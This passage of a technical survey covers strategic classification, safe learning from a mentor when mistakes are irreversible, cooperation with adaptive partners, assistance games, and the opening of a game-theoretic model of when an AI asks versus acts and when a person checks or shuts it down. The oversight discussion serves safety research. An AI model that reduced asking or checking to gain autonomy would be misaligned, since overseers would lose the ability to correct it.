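A decision-maker can also make gaming less attractive by choosing between rules at random. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025), the decision-maker publishes a set of classifiers and the probability of using each, then draws one separately for each applicant. The best mixture is at least as good as the best single classifier, because always using one classifier is itself a mixture.

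Suppose the bank has two tests, and cheating on either costs 1.5. If the bank always uses the same test, an applicant who would fail it will cheat, because cheating gains 2. If the bank picks the test by tossing a coin, cheating on one test gains only 1 on average, and cheating on both costs 3 to gain 2, so an applicant who would fail both doesn't cheat. Nor does an applicant who already passes one test, because cheating on the other also gains only 1 on average. If cheating costs only 0.8 per test but nobody can cheat on both, applicants still cheat, but it works only half the time.

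Mixing helps when these effects stop more unqualified people than qualified ones. Geary and Gouk tested mixtures of two decision trees on three datasets, allowing for gaming. At the levels of gaming difficulty that favoured mixing most, the mixtures were 8 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the best single tree. The advantage disappeared when gaming was very easy or very hard, and adding more trees helped little. Randomisation can also give two identical applicants different decisions, and applicants need some way to check that the draw is fair.

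Keeping a fixed rule secret is a less reliable defence. Hardt and colleagues warn that the rule may leak or that outsiders may work it out from its decisions. Geary and Gouk simulated this with applicants who shared their results, 5% of which were wrong. On a credit card fraud dataset, a secret tree at first did at least as well as the published mixture but fell behind within 100 shared results. The mixture kept its advantage because knowing the probabilities doesn't reveal the next draw.

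Secrecy can also make it harder for the decision-maker to learn. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies applicants who arrive one at a time and know only the past rules. The applicants respond to a weighted average of those rules, with each rule counting γ times as much as the one that followed it. The worst-case number of mistakes can then be 1/(1 − γ) or k times as large as with a published rule, where k is the largest number of different profiles that can be altered to look the same. If γ is 0.9, the first factor is 10.

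The first factor arises because applicants keep responding to old rules after the decision-maker has corrected them. The second arises because applicants who have to guess a secret rule may change their features and still not pass. The decision-maker may then see features that k different kinds of applicant could have adopted. If the rule is public, applicants who can't pass leave their features alone, so the decision-maker sees their true features.

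These results apply to learners that don't randomise and to the worst possible sequence of applicants, so they don't rule out secrecy in every case. A decision-maker could also reveal a set of candidate rules that includes the real one, but *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that choosing the best set is NP-hard in general.

### Designing without knowing people's costs

The bank's threshold of 70 was right only because the bank knew that a point costs 0.2. If a point costs 0.1, applicants can add 20 points, and a threshold of 70 lets in everyone who started above 50. Podimata (2025) notes in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* that most research in this field assumes the designer knows what applicants value and what changes cost them. This assumption is a serious problem because applicants have good reason to hide their costs from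 the bank.

A designer can plan for a range of costs. If the bank knows only that a point costs between 0.1 and 0.2, it can set the threshold at 75. With scores spread evenly, it then misjudges at most 5% of applicants, compared with up to 10% at a threshold of 70. Podimata describes an efficient algorithm by Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld that minimizes the worst-case loss over such a range. They also show that a designer who assumes a single cost gets no useful guarantee that holds for all data, unless the assumption is exactly right.

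In practice, a rough guess at how hard it is to game a classifier may still be better than ignoring gaming. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on about 7,000 posts from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They deliberately gave it a wrong estimate of that difficulty and varied how much the spammers gamed. The method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming.

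Designers can sometimes learn what they need from experience. The Strategic Perceptron, which Podimata also describes, makes a limited number of mistakes without knowing in advance how hard it is for applicants to change their features, but it requires a clear gap between qualified and unqualified people, and applicants who give best responses. Another method doesn't assume best responses and needs only a cap on how far anyone can change their features. If the designer knows only a list of possible manipulation patterns, the difficulty of learning grows roughly with the logarithm of the list's length.

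The developer uses the median to find out what raters want, so doesn't need to know this in advance. But the developer must assume the general form of each rater's aims, such as a single ideal length or a weighted sum of known features.

The designer needs to know less if the changes are real improvements. Attias, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Learning with Improvements*, study people who change their true qualifications, for instance by paying off debts. If the bank's applicants can improve by up to 10 points, any threshold from 60 to 70 gives zero error, because everyone the bank accepts is reliable by then and everyone who was reliable from the start can reach the threshold. If the 10 points come from gaming instead, only a threshold of 70 gives zero error.

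Most applicants can both improve and game the rules to some extent, so the bank has to know which changes make people more likely to repay. Podimata cites a result by Miller and others that designing rules to encourage improvement but not gaming is as hard as working out what causes what. Records of past applicants may not be enough, because they can show that people with more accounts repay more often without showing whether opening an account makes anyone more likely to repay.

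## Asking a fallible mentor for help when mistakes are permanent

A household robot has to heat a cottage that has two unlabelled valves. One starts the boiler, and the robot earns 1 point every day from then on. The other floods the boiler room beyond repair, and the robot earns nothing from then on. The robot also earns nothing while it leaves both valves shut.

Suppose T days remain and the robot opens the left valve with probability p and the right one otherwise. On average, it loses pT points if the left valve is the bad one and (1 − p)T if the right one is. One of these is at least T/2, so no strategy can guarantee an average loss below T/2. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

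The flooded room is a trap, which Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines as a state that, once entered, makes regret grow in proportion to time. Most proofs in learning theory exclude traps by assuming that every mistake can be undone, or that the learner is returned to the start at regular intervals. Others count regret only from the learner's present situation, so a robot that has flooded the room has no further regret, because nothing it does now matters. Kosoy points out that algorithms with such guarantees explore at random and eventually enter every trap they encounter.

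A learner that records only average outcomes can miss a trap no matter how much data it has. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves this with two environments that have identical averages. For example, a robot with 100 steps can cross a gap in 20 steps or take a detour in 24. Crossing is safe in the first environment but strands the robot 10% of the time in the second. Always taking the detour wastes 4 steps in the first environment, and always crossing wastes 4 steps on average in the second.

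### The mentor as the benchmark

If the robot can phone the cottage's owner, it needs to ask only one question, because it then sees which valve the owner opens and never has to try the other. A mentor can answer about the situation the robot is in now, while recordings for behavioural cloning cover only the situations the demonstrator happened to meet.

The robot can't tell from the owner's choice whether a third valve, which the owner never touches, would work even better. Without further assumptions, it can't safely find out, so the benchmark is the mentor's performance instead of the best possible one. Mentor-relative regret is the total reward the mentor would have earned minus the total the robot earns, when both start in the same state and each follows its own path. If the robot opens the bad valve when the owner would have opened the good one, its regret includes the reward lost every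 day after the flood, but the regret is zero if the owner would have opened the bad valve too.

A robot that asks for help at every step has no regret, so a useful guarantee also limits the number of questions. Usually, the fraction of steps on which the robot asks must approach zero as the run gets longer.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) deals only with safety. In each round, the robot sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor for help. Its score for the round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The product of these scores is the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run, and regret is the mentor's chance minus the robot's.

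An ordinary regret bound of √T would be useless here. Over 10,000 rounds, it allows the extra risks to add up to 100, an average of 1% per round, and the chance of surviving 10,000 rounds at that risk is practically zero. The total regret, not just the average, therefore has to shrink towards zero as the planned run gets longer.

In general this is impossible without constant supervision. Suppose a robot chooses between two actions each round based on a pressure gauge reading, and the gauge's range is divided into 10,000 intervals. In each interval, one action is safe and the other carries a risk that is zero at the interval's edges and 1 in 20,000 at its centre. A coin toss decides which action is safe in each interval, so an answer about one interval doesn't help with the others. If the robot asks 1,000 questions over a million rounds, it learns about at most a tenth of the intervals. It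 has to guess in the rest, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would certainly have survived. Plaut and colleagues prove that whenever the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the worst-case regret approaches 1, the largest possible value.

The robot can do better if it knows that the mentor's rule belongs to a simple enough class. A standard measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a rule for every combination of answers. Rules with a single cut-off, such as "open the valve if the pressure is above some level", have a VC dimension of 1. In the gauge example, the dimension is the number of intervals, which grows without limit in the proof. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are not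 too concentrated in one place. If an adversary can pick each situation exactly, the proof assumes a stricter condition, which even single cut-off rules fail. Plaut and colleagues show that the robot can still succeed with some classes that fail this condition, but they leave open whether a finite VC dimension is always enough.

### Borrowing answers from similar cases

The robot must also be able to use an answer in more than one situation. To allow this, Plaut and colleagues make an assumption they call local generalisation. Suppose the mentor would take action a in situation x and action b in situation y. Under the assumption, taking b instead of a in x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and y, where L is a fixed constant.

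The 2025 paper illustrates this with spots on an X-ray. A spot of 3 mm and one of 3.1 mm usually carry similar risks of cancer, so advice about one is nearly as good for the other. If L is 0.02 per millimetre, using advice about one spot for the other adds at most 0.2 percentage points of risk. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, size alone would be a bad measure of similarity, and a better one would place the two spots far apart. The robot must be able to measure how far a new situation is from earlier ones, but it doesn't need to be given L or told what the features mean.

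On a small random share of rounds, the algorithm has the robot ask the mentor what to do and reduces the weight of every candidate rule that would have given a different answer. On the other rounds, the robot picks a rule at random, favouring those with more weight, and finds the most similar recorded situation in which the mentor took the action that the rule recommends. If that situation is too different from the current one, the robot asks the mentor; otherwise, it takes the action.

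The random questions limit how often the robot departs from the mentor's choice, and the distance check limits how much risk each departure adds, because the mentor took the same action in a nearby situation. With n features and T rounds, the total regret is on the order of T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is on the order of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. For one feature and a million rounds, this gives one percentage point of extra risk and 100,000 questions, ignoring constants.

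### When actions decide what comes next

The 2024 paper compares the robot and the mentor on the same sequence of situations, so it doesn't count the harm a robot does by getting into a situation where even the mentor would do badly. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues instead compare the robot's run with a separate run by the mentor, in a Markov decision process with no resets and possibly irreversible actions. They count ordinary reward as well as safety.

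The proof of the regret bound builds on the safety result. The robot never observes the risks, so its safety bound holds simultaneously for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalisation. One such definition is "ending up in a worse state than the mentor would have". If the total extra risk over T steps is R, the regret is at most (T + 1)R. For example, if R is 2% over 1,000 steps, the expected loss is at most about 20 points, even if ending up in a worse state means losing every later point.

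Both the regret and the number of questions are then of the order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again apart from logarithms. Both averages per step fall to zero, but with many features they fall extremely slowly:

| Features | Average regret per step, or share of steps with a question, after a million steps | Steps until it falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

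These figures leave out constants. The bound is weak because covering the space of situations takes so many answers. Halving the distance between known cases takes twice as many answers with one feature and about 1,000 times as many with ten. Ortner and Ryabko found the same exponent in 2012 for environments in which every mistake is recoverable, so irreversibility is probably not the cause.

Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Starting with recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of questions it asks. A harder problem is that the proof requires the algorithm to measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, and no existing detector comes close. A robot that mistakes a new danger for a familiar case will act without asking for help.

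### Learning to do better than the mentor

Kosoy compares the robot with the best possible policy rather than with the mentor, whom Kosoy calls an advisor. The mentor must be "sane", meaning that in every state the mentor avoids actions that destroy long-term value and takes a best action with a probability above some ε.

A sane mentor can be mediocre. Suppose a driver chooses at random among four safe routes and never uses a fifth, which crosses a weak bridge. A robot that sometimes lets this person drive learns from their choices that the four routes are safe. It learns from its own travel times which of them is fastest, then takes that route every day. Unlike the robots in the previous guarantees, it uses the rewards it observes.

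The robot starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which must be correct. Each describes both how the environment works and how the mentor behaves. The robot discards hypotheses that become sufficiently improbable. At regular intervals, it draws one of the remaining hypotheses, favouring the more probable ones, and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the mentor would never take that action in the current situation. If one does, the robot lets the mentor choose the action.

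Let h be the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount rate. If all other quantities stay fixed, the total regret is at most on the order of h^(3/4), and the number of decisions left to the mentor is typically on the order of h^(1/4). At a horizon of a million steps, these are about 32,000 points and 32 decisions. But the regret bound also contains a factor that grows with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. With only ten hypotheses, this factor is about 32 and raises the bound to a million points, the most the robot could lose. The theorem shows that a robot can safely learn to beat a mentor, but it requires finite numbers of states and actions and doesn't give a useful figure for a realistic task.

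### Assuming the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows environments whose behaviour depends on the entire past, and doesn't assume that similar situations need similar actions. Its agent assigns a probability to each world-model in a possibly infinite list. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then considers each policy's worst result under any of these models, and prefers the policy whose worst result is best.

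The agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random and calculates how well the mentor would do. It asks the mentor for help if this result beats the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if that worst case is zero. The probability of asking falls towards zero over time, and the agent's expected future reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. For instance, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth ½, the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. However, the comparison starts from the agent's situation at that point, so it doesn't count earlier damage, and the theorem gives no limit on how long the agent takes to catch up.

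A separate theorem concerns safety. Take any event that has never happened, such as an explosion in the boiler room, and imagine a twin of the true world-model in which all rewards stop once it happens. Until then, the twin makes exactly the same predictions as the true model, so no evidence can count against it. If β is high enough to keep the twin among the models under consideration, the worst case for causing the explosion is zero reward. The agent then picks another action or asks. The chance that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most

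(1 − β) / w,

where w is the probability that it gave the twin at the start. The designers don't need to describe the event or even think of it, though checking whether it has happened must not be too complex a calculation.

The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If w is 1 in 100,000, a β of 95% gives a bound of 5,000, which is meaningless because a probability can't exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 1% requires a β of 99.99999%. Letting the mentor act alone for a while first can raise w. The same argument covers beneficial events that have never happened, so a very cautious agent may leave those to the mentor as well. Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an ideal, because the calculations are feasible only for very simple lists of models.

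In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) apply the same caution to copying the mentor. Suppose two models of the mentor remain plausible, and one predicts the left valve with 80% probability and the right with 20%, while the other predicts 60% and 40%. The learner takes the lower figure for each action, so it opens the left valve with 60% probability, opens the right with 20%, and asks the mentor with the remaining 20%. In a simulated travel agency with three fussy clients, a learner with about half a million models asked for help an average of 487 times, or for about 4% of the recommendations. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

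| Method | What the mentor must be like | What the robot achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues (2024) | Follows a fixed rule from a known, simple class; answers carry over to similar situations | Almost the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe |
| Plaut and colleagues (2025) | The same | Almost the mentor's total reward, even with irreversible actions |
| Kosoy | Never enters a trap; takes a best action with probability above ε | Almost the best possible reward |
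| Cohen and Hutter | Is on the robot's list of possible mentors | Eventually at least the mentor's reward from then on; rarely causes an unprecedented event itself |
| Cohen and colleagues | Is on the robot's list of possible mentors | Limits the probability of events that are unlikely under the mentor |

### A mentor who occasionally slips

If following the mentor's rule carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe in every round, the mentor has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds and a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. A robot that does nearly as well as the mentor will almost certainly fail within 10,000 rounds, so the guarantee of Plaut, Zhu and Russell becomes trivial.

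Their model covers such a risk when it comes from the world, for instance when sound advice occasionally fails. It doesn't cover a mentor who usually gives the correct answer but sometimes says "left" instead of "right", because the mentor must always answer the same way in the same situation. Such a slip could do lasting damage, because the robot records the answer and may treat it as permission to do the same in similar situations.

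Kosoy's proof requires the mentor's probability of entering a trap to be exactly zero. If the owner opens the bad valve once in a billion visits, every remaining hypothesis may correctly allow for that action. The safety check then no longer stops the robot from opening the valve, and the robot will open it if it is following a hypothesis that wrongly rates this as the best action. It would probably be enough for the mentor to choose traps much less often than best actions, but someone would have to know roughly how rarely the mentor chooses them.

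Asking for help is the dangerous step for Cohen and Hutter's agent, because their safety theorem allows the mentor to cause a catastrophe. If the agent asks 1,000 times and the mentor has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each time, the chance of at least one is 63%. Their proof shows that the agent asks less often over time, but it doesn't cap the total number of questions.

Cohen and colleagues address random slips most directly. Suppose the mentor's true behaviour is among the plausible models and includes a 0.1% chance of opening the bad valve. The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it, so it opens that valve by itself at most 0.1% of the time. If it also asks for help 20% of the time, the mentor adds another 0.02%, for a total risk at this step of at most 0.12%, compared with 0.1% for the mentor alone. These increases can accumulate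 over a long run, so the overall bound is looser, but the designers don't have to know which valve is dangerous or how often the mentor slips.

### A mentor who is wrong in unfamiliar cases

These robots ask for help most often in unusual situations, which people tend to know least about. Suppose 2% of situations are unusual, and the mentor is wrong in half of those but always right otherwise. A random check of the mentor's answers would find a 1% error rate, but half of the answers to the robot's questions about unusual situations would be wrong. Mentor-relative regret doesn't show this problem because it compares the robot with the mentor, who would have made the same mistakes.

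Asking the mentor to choose an action demands less of the mentor than asking them to veto the robot's choices. Cohen and Hutter note that people may fail to recognize a dangerous plan when they watch someone else carry it out, even if they would never have come up with it themselves. Letting the mentor choose therefore helps when causing harm would take an elaborate plan, but not when the mentor's own first choice would be the mistake.

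*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) allows for "corrupt" states in which the mentor and the reward signal both become unreliable. For example, smoke might cover the camera through which the owner gives directions. The guarantee still holds if the mentor never leads the robot from a reliable state into a corrupt one and if there is always a nearly optimal way to avoid corrupt states. Kosoy concedes that these conditions are still unrealistic for humans. They also rule out using the robot to prevent disasters that the mentor couldn't have prevented alone.

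### A hostile mentor

A hostile owner can tell the robot to open the bad valve. The robot obeys and floods the room, but its regret is zero because it did as well as its mentor. Both guarantees by Plaut and co-authors still hold if the hostile owner follows a fixed rule from the known class, but doing as well as a hostile mentor doesn't prevent disasters. Kosoy's guarantee no longer applies, because the owner isn't sane. Cohen and Hutter's agent still probably won't be the first to cause a disaster by its own action, but the owner can cause one the first time the agent asks for help.

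As with the eleven advisers, consulting several mentors helps only if most of them are honest and they don't share blind spots. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to abandon an application if no such mentor exists.

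## Working with a partner who is also adapting

Suppose a person and a kitchen robot cook supper together every evening. Each prepares half the ingredients, so they have to choose the same dish, without being able to talk. If the robot prepares for soup on Monday, the person may expect soup on Tuesday, or may give up on the robot and heat a ready meal. The person's behaviour depends on the robot's past choices, whereas a mentor with a fixed policy would do the same thing in the same situation whatever the robot had done before.

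When two learners adapt at similar speeds, each responds to what the other used to do. *Deep mechanism design* compares them to two pedestrians who collide because both step aside in the same direction.

### Regret when the partner reacts

Suppose supper earns both of them 2 points if their choices match and nothing if they don't. A ready meal earns 1 point whatever the robot has prepared.

| | Person makes soup | Person makes salad | Person heats a ready meal |
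|---|---|---|---|
| Robot prepares for soup | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot prepares for salad | 0 | 2 | 1 |

These payoffs come from *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022). One possible partner in the paper is a soup lover, who makes soup as long as the robot prepares for it. If the robot prepares for salad even once, the soup lover heats a ready meal every evening from then on.

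A robot that starts with salad earns nothing on the first evening and 1 point on every later one. Ordinary, or external, regret compares this total with what the best fixed action would have earned against the person's recorded choices. After 1,000 evenings, 999 of those choices are ready meals, and soup and salad earn the same against a ready meal. Soup would have earned 2 more points on the first evening, so the external regret is only 0.002 points per evening.

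Adaptive regret takes the person's reactions into account. It is

max V(e, φ) − V(π, φ),

where V is the long-run average reward, φ is the partner's strategy, π is the robot's strategy and the maximum is over a chosen list of comparison strategies e. A robot that had prepared for soup from the beginning would have earned 2 points every evening, so the adaptive regret is 1 point per evening. External regret is almost zero because it treats the ready meals as something that would have happened anyway.

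Now suppose the robot doesn't know whether its partner is the soup lover or a salad lover, who behaves the same way with the dishes reversed. The robot must prepare for soup to get the soup lover's cooperation, but doing so even once loses the salad lover's for good. No strategy can therefore average 2 points with both. The robot gets the best guarantee by tossing a coin on the first evening to choose a dish, then preparing for that dish every evening. With either partner, it is equally likely to average 2 points or 1 point, so its expected average is 1.5 points and its adaptive regret is 0.5.

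This is the same problem as the two unlabelled valves, except that there is no owner to phone. Few people would punish a single mistake forever, but Loftin and Oliehoek point out that someone might well switch to a safe fallback after a partner does something unexpected.

### Partners who forgive

A robot can recover from a bad start if its partner eventually forgives. How long that takes turns out to matter.

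A flexible partner lets the robot test any fixed action within a bounded time. If the robot repeats one action for s rounds, its average reward over those rounds must be within c/s^r of that action's long-run value, in expectation. The numbers c and r must be the same whatever happened earlier, and r must be above 1/4. For example, with c = 2 and r = 1/2, 400 rounds are enough to bring the average within 0.1 in expectation. The strategic experts algorithm (de Farias and Megiddo, 2003) tries out strategies for longer and longer periods, and guarantees zero adaptive regret in the long run against flexible partners.

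Many natural ways of learning are not flexible. In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, a person counts how often the robot has prepared for each dish and makes the dish that would do best against those frequencies. Suppose the robot prepares for soup 100 times and then switches to salad. Soup still leads the count, so the person keeps making soup and the robot earns nothing for the next 100 evenings. After 10,000 evenings of soup, the wait would be 10,000 evenings, so no fixed trial period is always long enough. One later algorithm lets the necessary trial period grow, but more slowly than the fourth root of the number of rounds played, which is 10 after 10,000 rounds.

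However, fictitious play is open-ended, meaning that if the robot commits to any fixed action, its long-run average reward will not depend on what happened before. Reaching that average may take arbitrarily long. Loftin and Oliehoek prove that fictitious play is open-ended in every fully cooperative game with finitely many actions. Every flexible partner is also open-ended, but the soup lover is neither.

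### The cooperation impossibility theorem

Loftin and Oliehoek's main theorem shows that no learner can succeed with every open-ended partner. Suppose there are N dishes, and the robot earns 1 point if it chooses the same dish as the person and nothing otherwise. Whatever learning algorithm the robot uses, some open-ended partner causes an adaptive regret of at least

½ × ((N − 2)/N − δ)²,

where δ can be as small as desired. The bound is about 0.06 for three dishes, 0.32 for ten and 0.48 for a hundred. It approaches one half, in a game where the most the robot could lose is 1.

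For each kind of learner, the proof constructs a partner that exploits it. A robot that eventually settles on one dish can settle too early. Its partner cooks at random until the robot has almost certainly settled, then cooperates only on the dish the robot was least likely to choose. With ten dishes, the robot has at most a 10% chance of having settled on that dish. Otherwise, the robot matches the partner one evening in ten, when it could have matched them every evening. Overall, its regret is at least about 0.8.

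A robot that never stops switching dishes can give up on each one too early. This happens if its partner knows the algorithm, predicts how long the robot will stay with each dish, and cooks at random until just after the robot is due to switch. The robot almost always moves on before the partner starts cooperating. It earns about 0.1 points per evening, although it could have earned 1 by staying with any dish, so its regret is about 0.9.

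If the robot leaves it to chance whether it ever settles, the partner uses whichever of these tactics does more damage. Even if the robot balances the two risks, its regret is at least 0.32. The same bound applies if we forgive the robot's early mistakes when measuring regret, because an open-ended partner already forgives them.

The partner in this proof knows the robot's algorithm and times their cooperation to defeat it, which no real cook would do. If the robot leaves settling to chance, the partner's plan may even be impossible for any computer to calculate. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable learner could succeed with every computable open-ended partner. Their theorem shows that a guarantee needs a stronger assumption about how people adapt than that they eventually forgive, but not that cooperation usually fails.

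### Limiting how far people reason

Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that people reason about their partners only to a limited depth. In a cognitive hierarchy, a level-0 partner behaves in a fixed way, a level-1 partner adapts to level-0 partners, and a level-2 partner adapts to partners who are also adapting. Capping the level might exclude partners who cooperate only when it is too late, because nobody would gain by behaving like that with a plausible partner. They left the regret bound under this assumption to future work.

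In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) turned the hierarchy into a training method. In a simulated kitchen with three recipes, they trained level-1 programs with partners that followed fixed rules. They then froze those programs and used them as partners to train a level-2 program. The level-1 programs learned to wait, committing to a recipe after their partner in 85.5% of episodes. The level-2 program learned to commit first, doing so about 80% of the time, and its partner usually followed.

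This program succeeded in 82% of episodes with adaptive partners it had not trained with, compared with 63% for the same design trained only with fixed partners. Programs that had learned together succeeded every time with their own training partner but only 18.75% of the time with others, probably because each pair had developed arbitrary signals that other partners had not learned. Biswas and colleagues prove that nested training prevents such private signals if some policy is optimal with every training partner, but they don't prove a bound on the loss with a real person.

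In a test with 25 people, participants delivered the dish in 79.6% of episodes with the nested program and in 52.0% with the strongest rival method. The success rate with the nested program also rose from one episode to the next, while the rival's stayed flat. This is good evidence that practice with adaptive partners helps in this game, but the game has only three recipes, so few of the misunderstandings that occur in a real kitchen can arise.

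### Learning a population's habits

Recordings of people working with each other can replace some of the guesswork about a partner. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) allows each person to have private aims but assumes that the population is socially intelligent.

The members must be consistent, meaning that each person's average external regret will almost certainly be small whatever their partner does. For instance, someone whose partner always prepares for soup soon learns to make soup if that is best for them. Any two members must also be compatible, meaning that when paired, they will almost certainly do nearly as well as in some equilibrium for which no other equilibrium is better for both.

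Consistency doesn't guarantee that partners reach the best outcome. If two people each get 2 points when both choose soup and 1 when both choose salad, they may be consistent and still settle on salad, because neither gains by switching alone. Loftin and colleagues prove that a robot may not learn to do better even from unlimited recordings of a consistent population.

Compatible people who aren't consistent may punish outsiders forever. Suppose they recognize each other by a handshake in which each person makes four moves that also reveal what that person wants. With three options for each move, a pair can produce 3⁸ = 6,561 different openings. If all are equally likely, a robot needs recordings of about 5,900 of them to have a 90% chance of passing as a member.

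When the population is both consistent and compatible, the robot can imitate and then commit. It first copies the recorded behaviour for a short opening, long enough for a compatible pair to reach a good arrangement. It then uses how often each combination of actions occurred to calculate a fixed strategy against which the person's best reply earns them, on average, at least as much as they did during the opening. The robot keeps to this strategy for the rest of the game. Because the person is consistent, they will find a reply that is almost as good as the best one.

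The guarantee limits altruistic regret, which is how far the person falls short of what they would earn in the least favourable of those good equilibria. It contains a term for imperfect imitation, which is at most

N^(2(m+1)) × |Θ| × m² × ln K / K,

where N is the number of actions, m the length of the opening, |Θ| the number of types of person and K the number of recordings. With two actions, two types and an opening of five rounds, 100 million recordings reduce this term to about 0.04. That is a huge number for such a small game, but imitating a whole game of 100 rounds would replace the factor 2¹² with 2²⁰². The saving is large only if people reach a good arrangement quickly. The recordings must also state what each person wanted, which ordinary logs of behaviour do not.

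### A shared reward and a private preference

In an assistance game, a person and a machine assistant share a reward that depends on the person's current preference, which only the person knows. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a version that repeats for T rounds. In each round, the person has a preference and takes an action. The assistant sees only the action, then takes its own. The shared reward is between 0 and 1.

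Suppose a builder has three hand signals and a robot assistant that can fetch any one of twenty toolboxes, each of which suits some jobs. A raised fist is useless unless the robot brings the right toolbox for it, so the two policies need to fit together. Assistance regret therefore uses the best pair of fixed policies in hindsight as its benchmark:

α × (total reward of the best pair) − (total reward earned).

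Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient learning algorithms for both sides. With α = 1 − 1/e, or 63.2%, the regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The average reward therefore eventually reaches at least 63.2% of what the best pair would have earned.

The toolbox example shows where this fraction comes from. With three signals, the robot can use at most three toolboxes, so the best pair uses the three that together suit the most jobs. A quick method adds one toolbox at a time, always choosing the one that suits the most jobs not yet covered. Each addition closes at least a third of the remaining gap to the best possible total, so after three additions the total is at most (2/3)³, or about 30%, below the best. With k signals, the shortfall is at most (1 − 1/k)^k, which rises towards 1/e, or about 36.8%, as k grows. The paper's algorithm is more elaborate because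 the person's action can also affect the reward, but it relies on the same diminishing returns.

Choosing the toolboxes is a maximum coverage problem. Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than a fraction 1 − 1/e of the best coverage is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues extend this to learning, showing that for any α above 1 − 1/e, no efficient algorithm can keep regret growing clearly more slowly than T unless RP = NP. That equality would mean every problem in NP has a fast randomized algorithm. The limit concerns computing time, so it doesn't matter in games small enough for a computer to try every pair of policies.

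The guarantee also takes a long time to become useful. If each side has three actions and the constant hidden in the bound is 1, the bound on the average extra loss falls to 0.1 only after about 10¹⁴ rounds. The person and the assistant can instead agree in advance on a code that lets the person announce a new policy for the assistant through a sequence of actions. The regret then grows with √T, and the bound falls to 0.1 after about two billion rounds.

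A more serious obstacle for human users is that the person must follow a prescribed learning rule. In each round, the person must calculate from all past preferences which pair of policies a single planner controlling both sides would choose, then play their half. The chosen pair rarely changes, and the assistant adapts quickly when it does, which avoids the pedestrians' problem. The assistant can use any of several standard algorithms, but no builder does the person's calculation in their head. The theorem therefore describes two cooperating programs better than it describes a program and an untrained user.

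The positive result allows preferences to change from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before the game begins. Suppose instead that an adaptive adversary chooses each job, and that there are ten jobs, each with its own toolbox, but only nine signals. In hindsight, some pair of policies would have been right at least 90% of the time, because the rarest job makes up at most a tenth of the sequence and the nine signals can cover the rest. During play, however, the person and the robot make their random choices separately, so the adversary can always find a job that they will get right at most half the time. They earn at most 50%, which is less than 63.2% of the best pair's 90% (about 57%). The positive result also doesn't cover a person who isn't adversarial but wants salad because the robot has made soup three times.

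### When to ask and when to check

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study a narrower problem, in which a trained machine proposes actions and both it and the person decide how much supervision to use. At each step, the machine either acts or asks, and at the same time the person either trusts or checks. The person can correct the action or shut the machine down only if the machine asks and the person checks.

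Their first theorem gives two conditions under which more autonomy is safe. The game must have a potential, a single function that changes by exactly as much as a player's expected reward whenever that player alone changes policy. Each player's expected reward is then the potential plus a private part that the player can't influence. The second condition, called the ask-burden condition, requires that the person's private part does not fall when the machine acts instead of asking. If both conditions hold, then in any situation where the machine doesn't lose by acting instead of asking, the person doesn't lose either.

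For example, suppose the machine gains 3 points when it stops asking questions. The potential rises by 3, so if the ask-burden condition holds, the person gains at least 3. If the person valued the questions themselves at 5 points, perhaps as a way to learn, the condition would fail and the person would lose 2.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the machine and the person the same reward. In their first experiment, Overman and Bayati used a penalty of 50 for an unsafe action and a cost of 0.1 each for asking and checking. Leaving aside a small charge for every step, the reward in a dangerous situation is:

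| | Person trusts | Person checks |
|---|---|---|
| Machine acts | −50 | −50.1 |
| Machine asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

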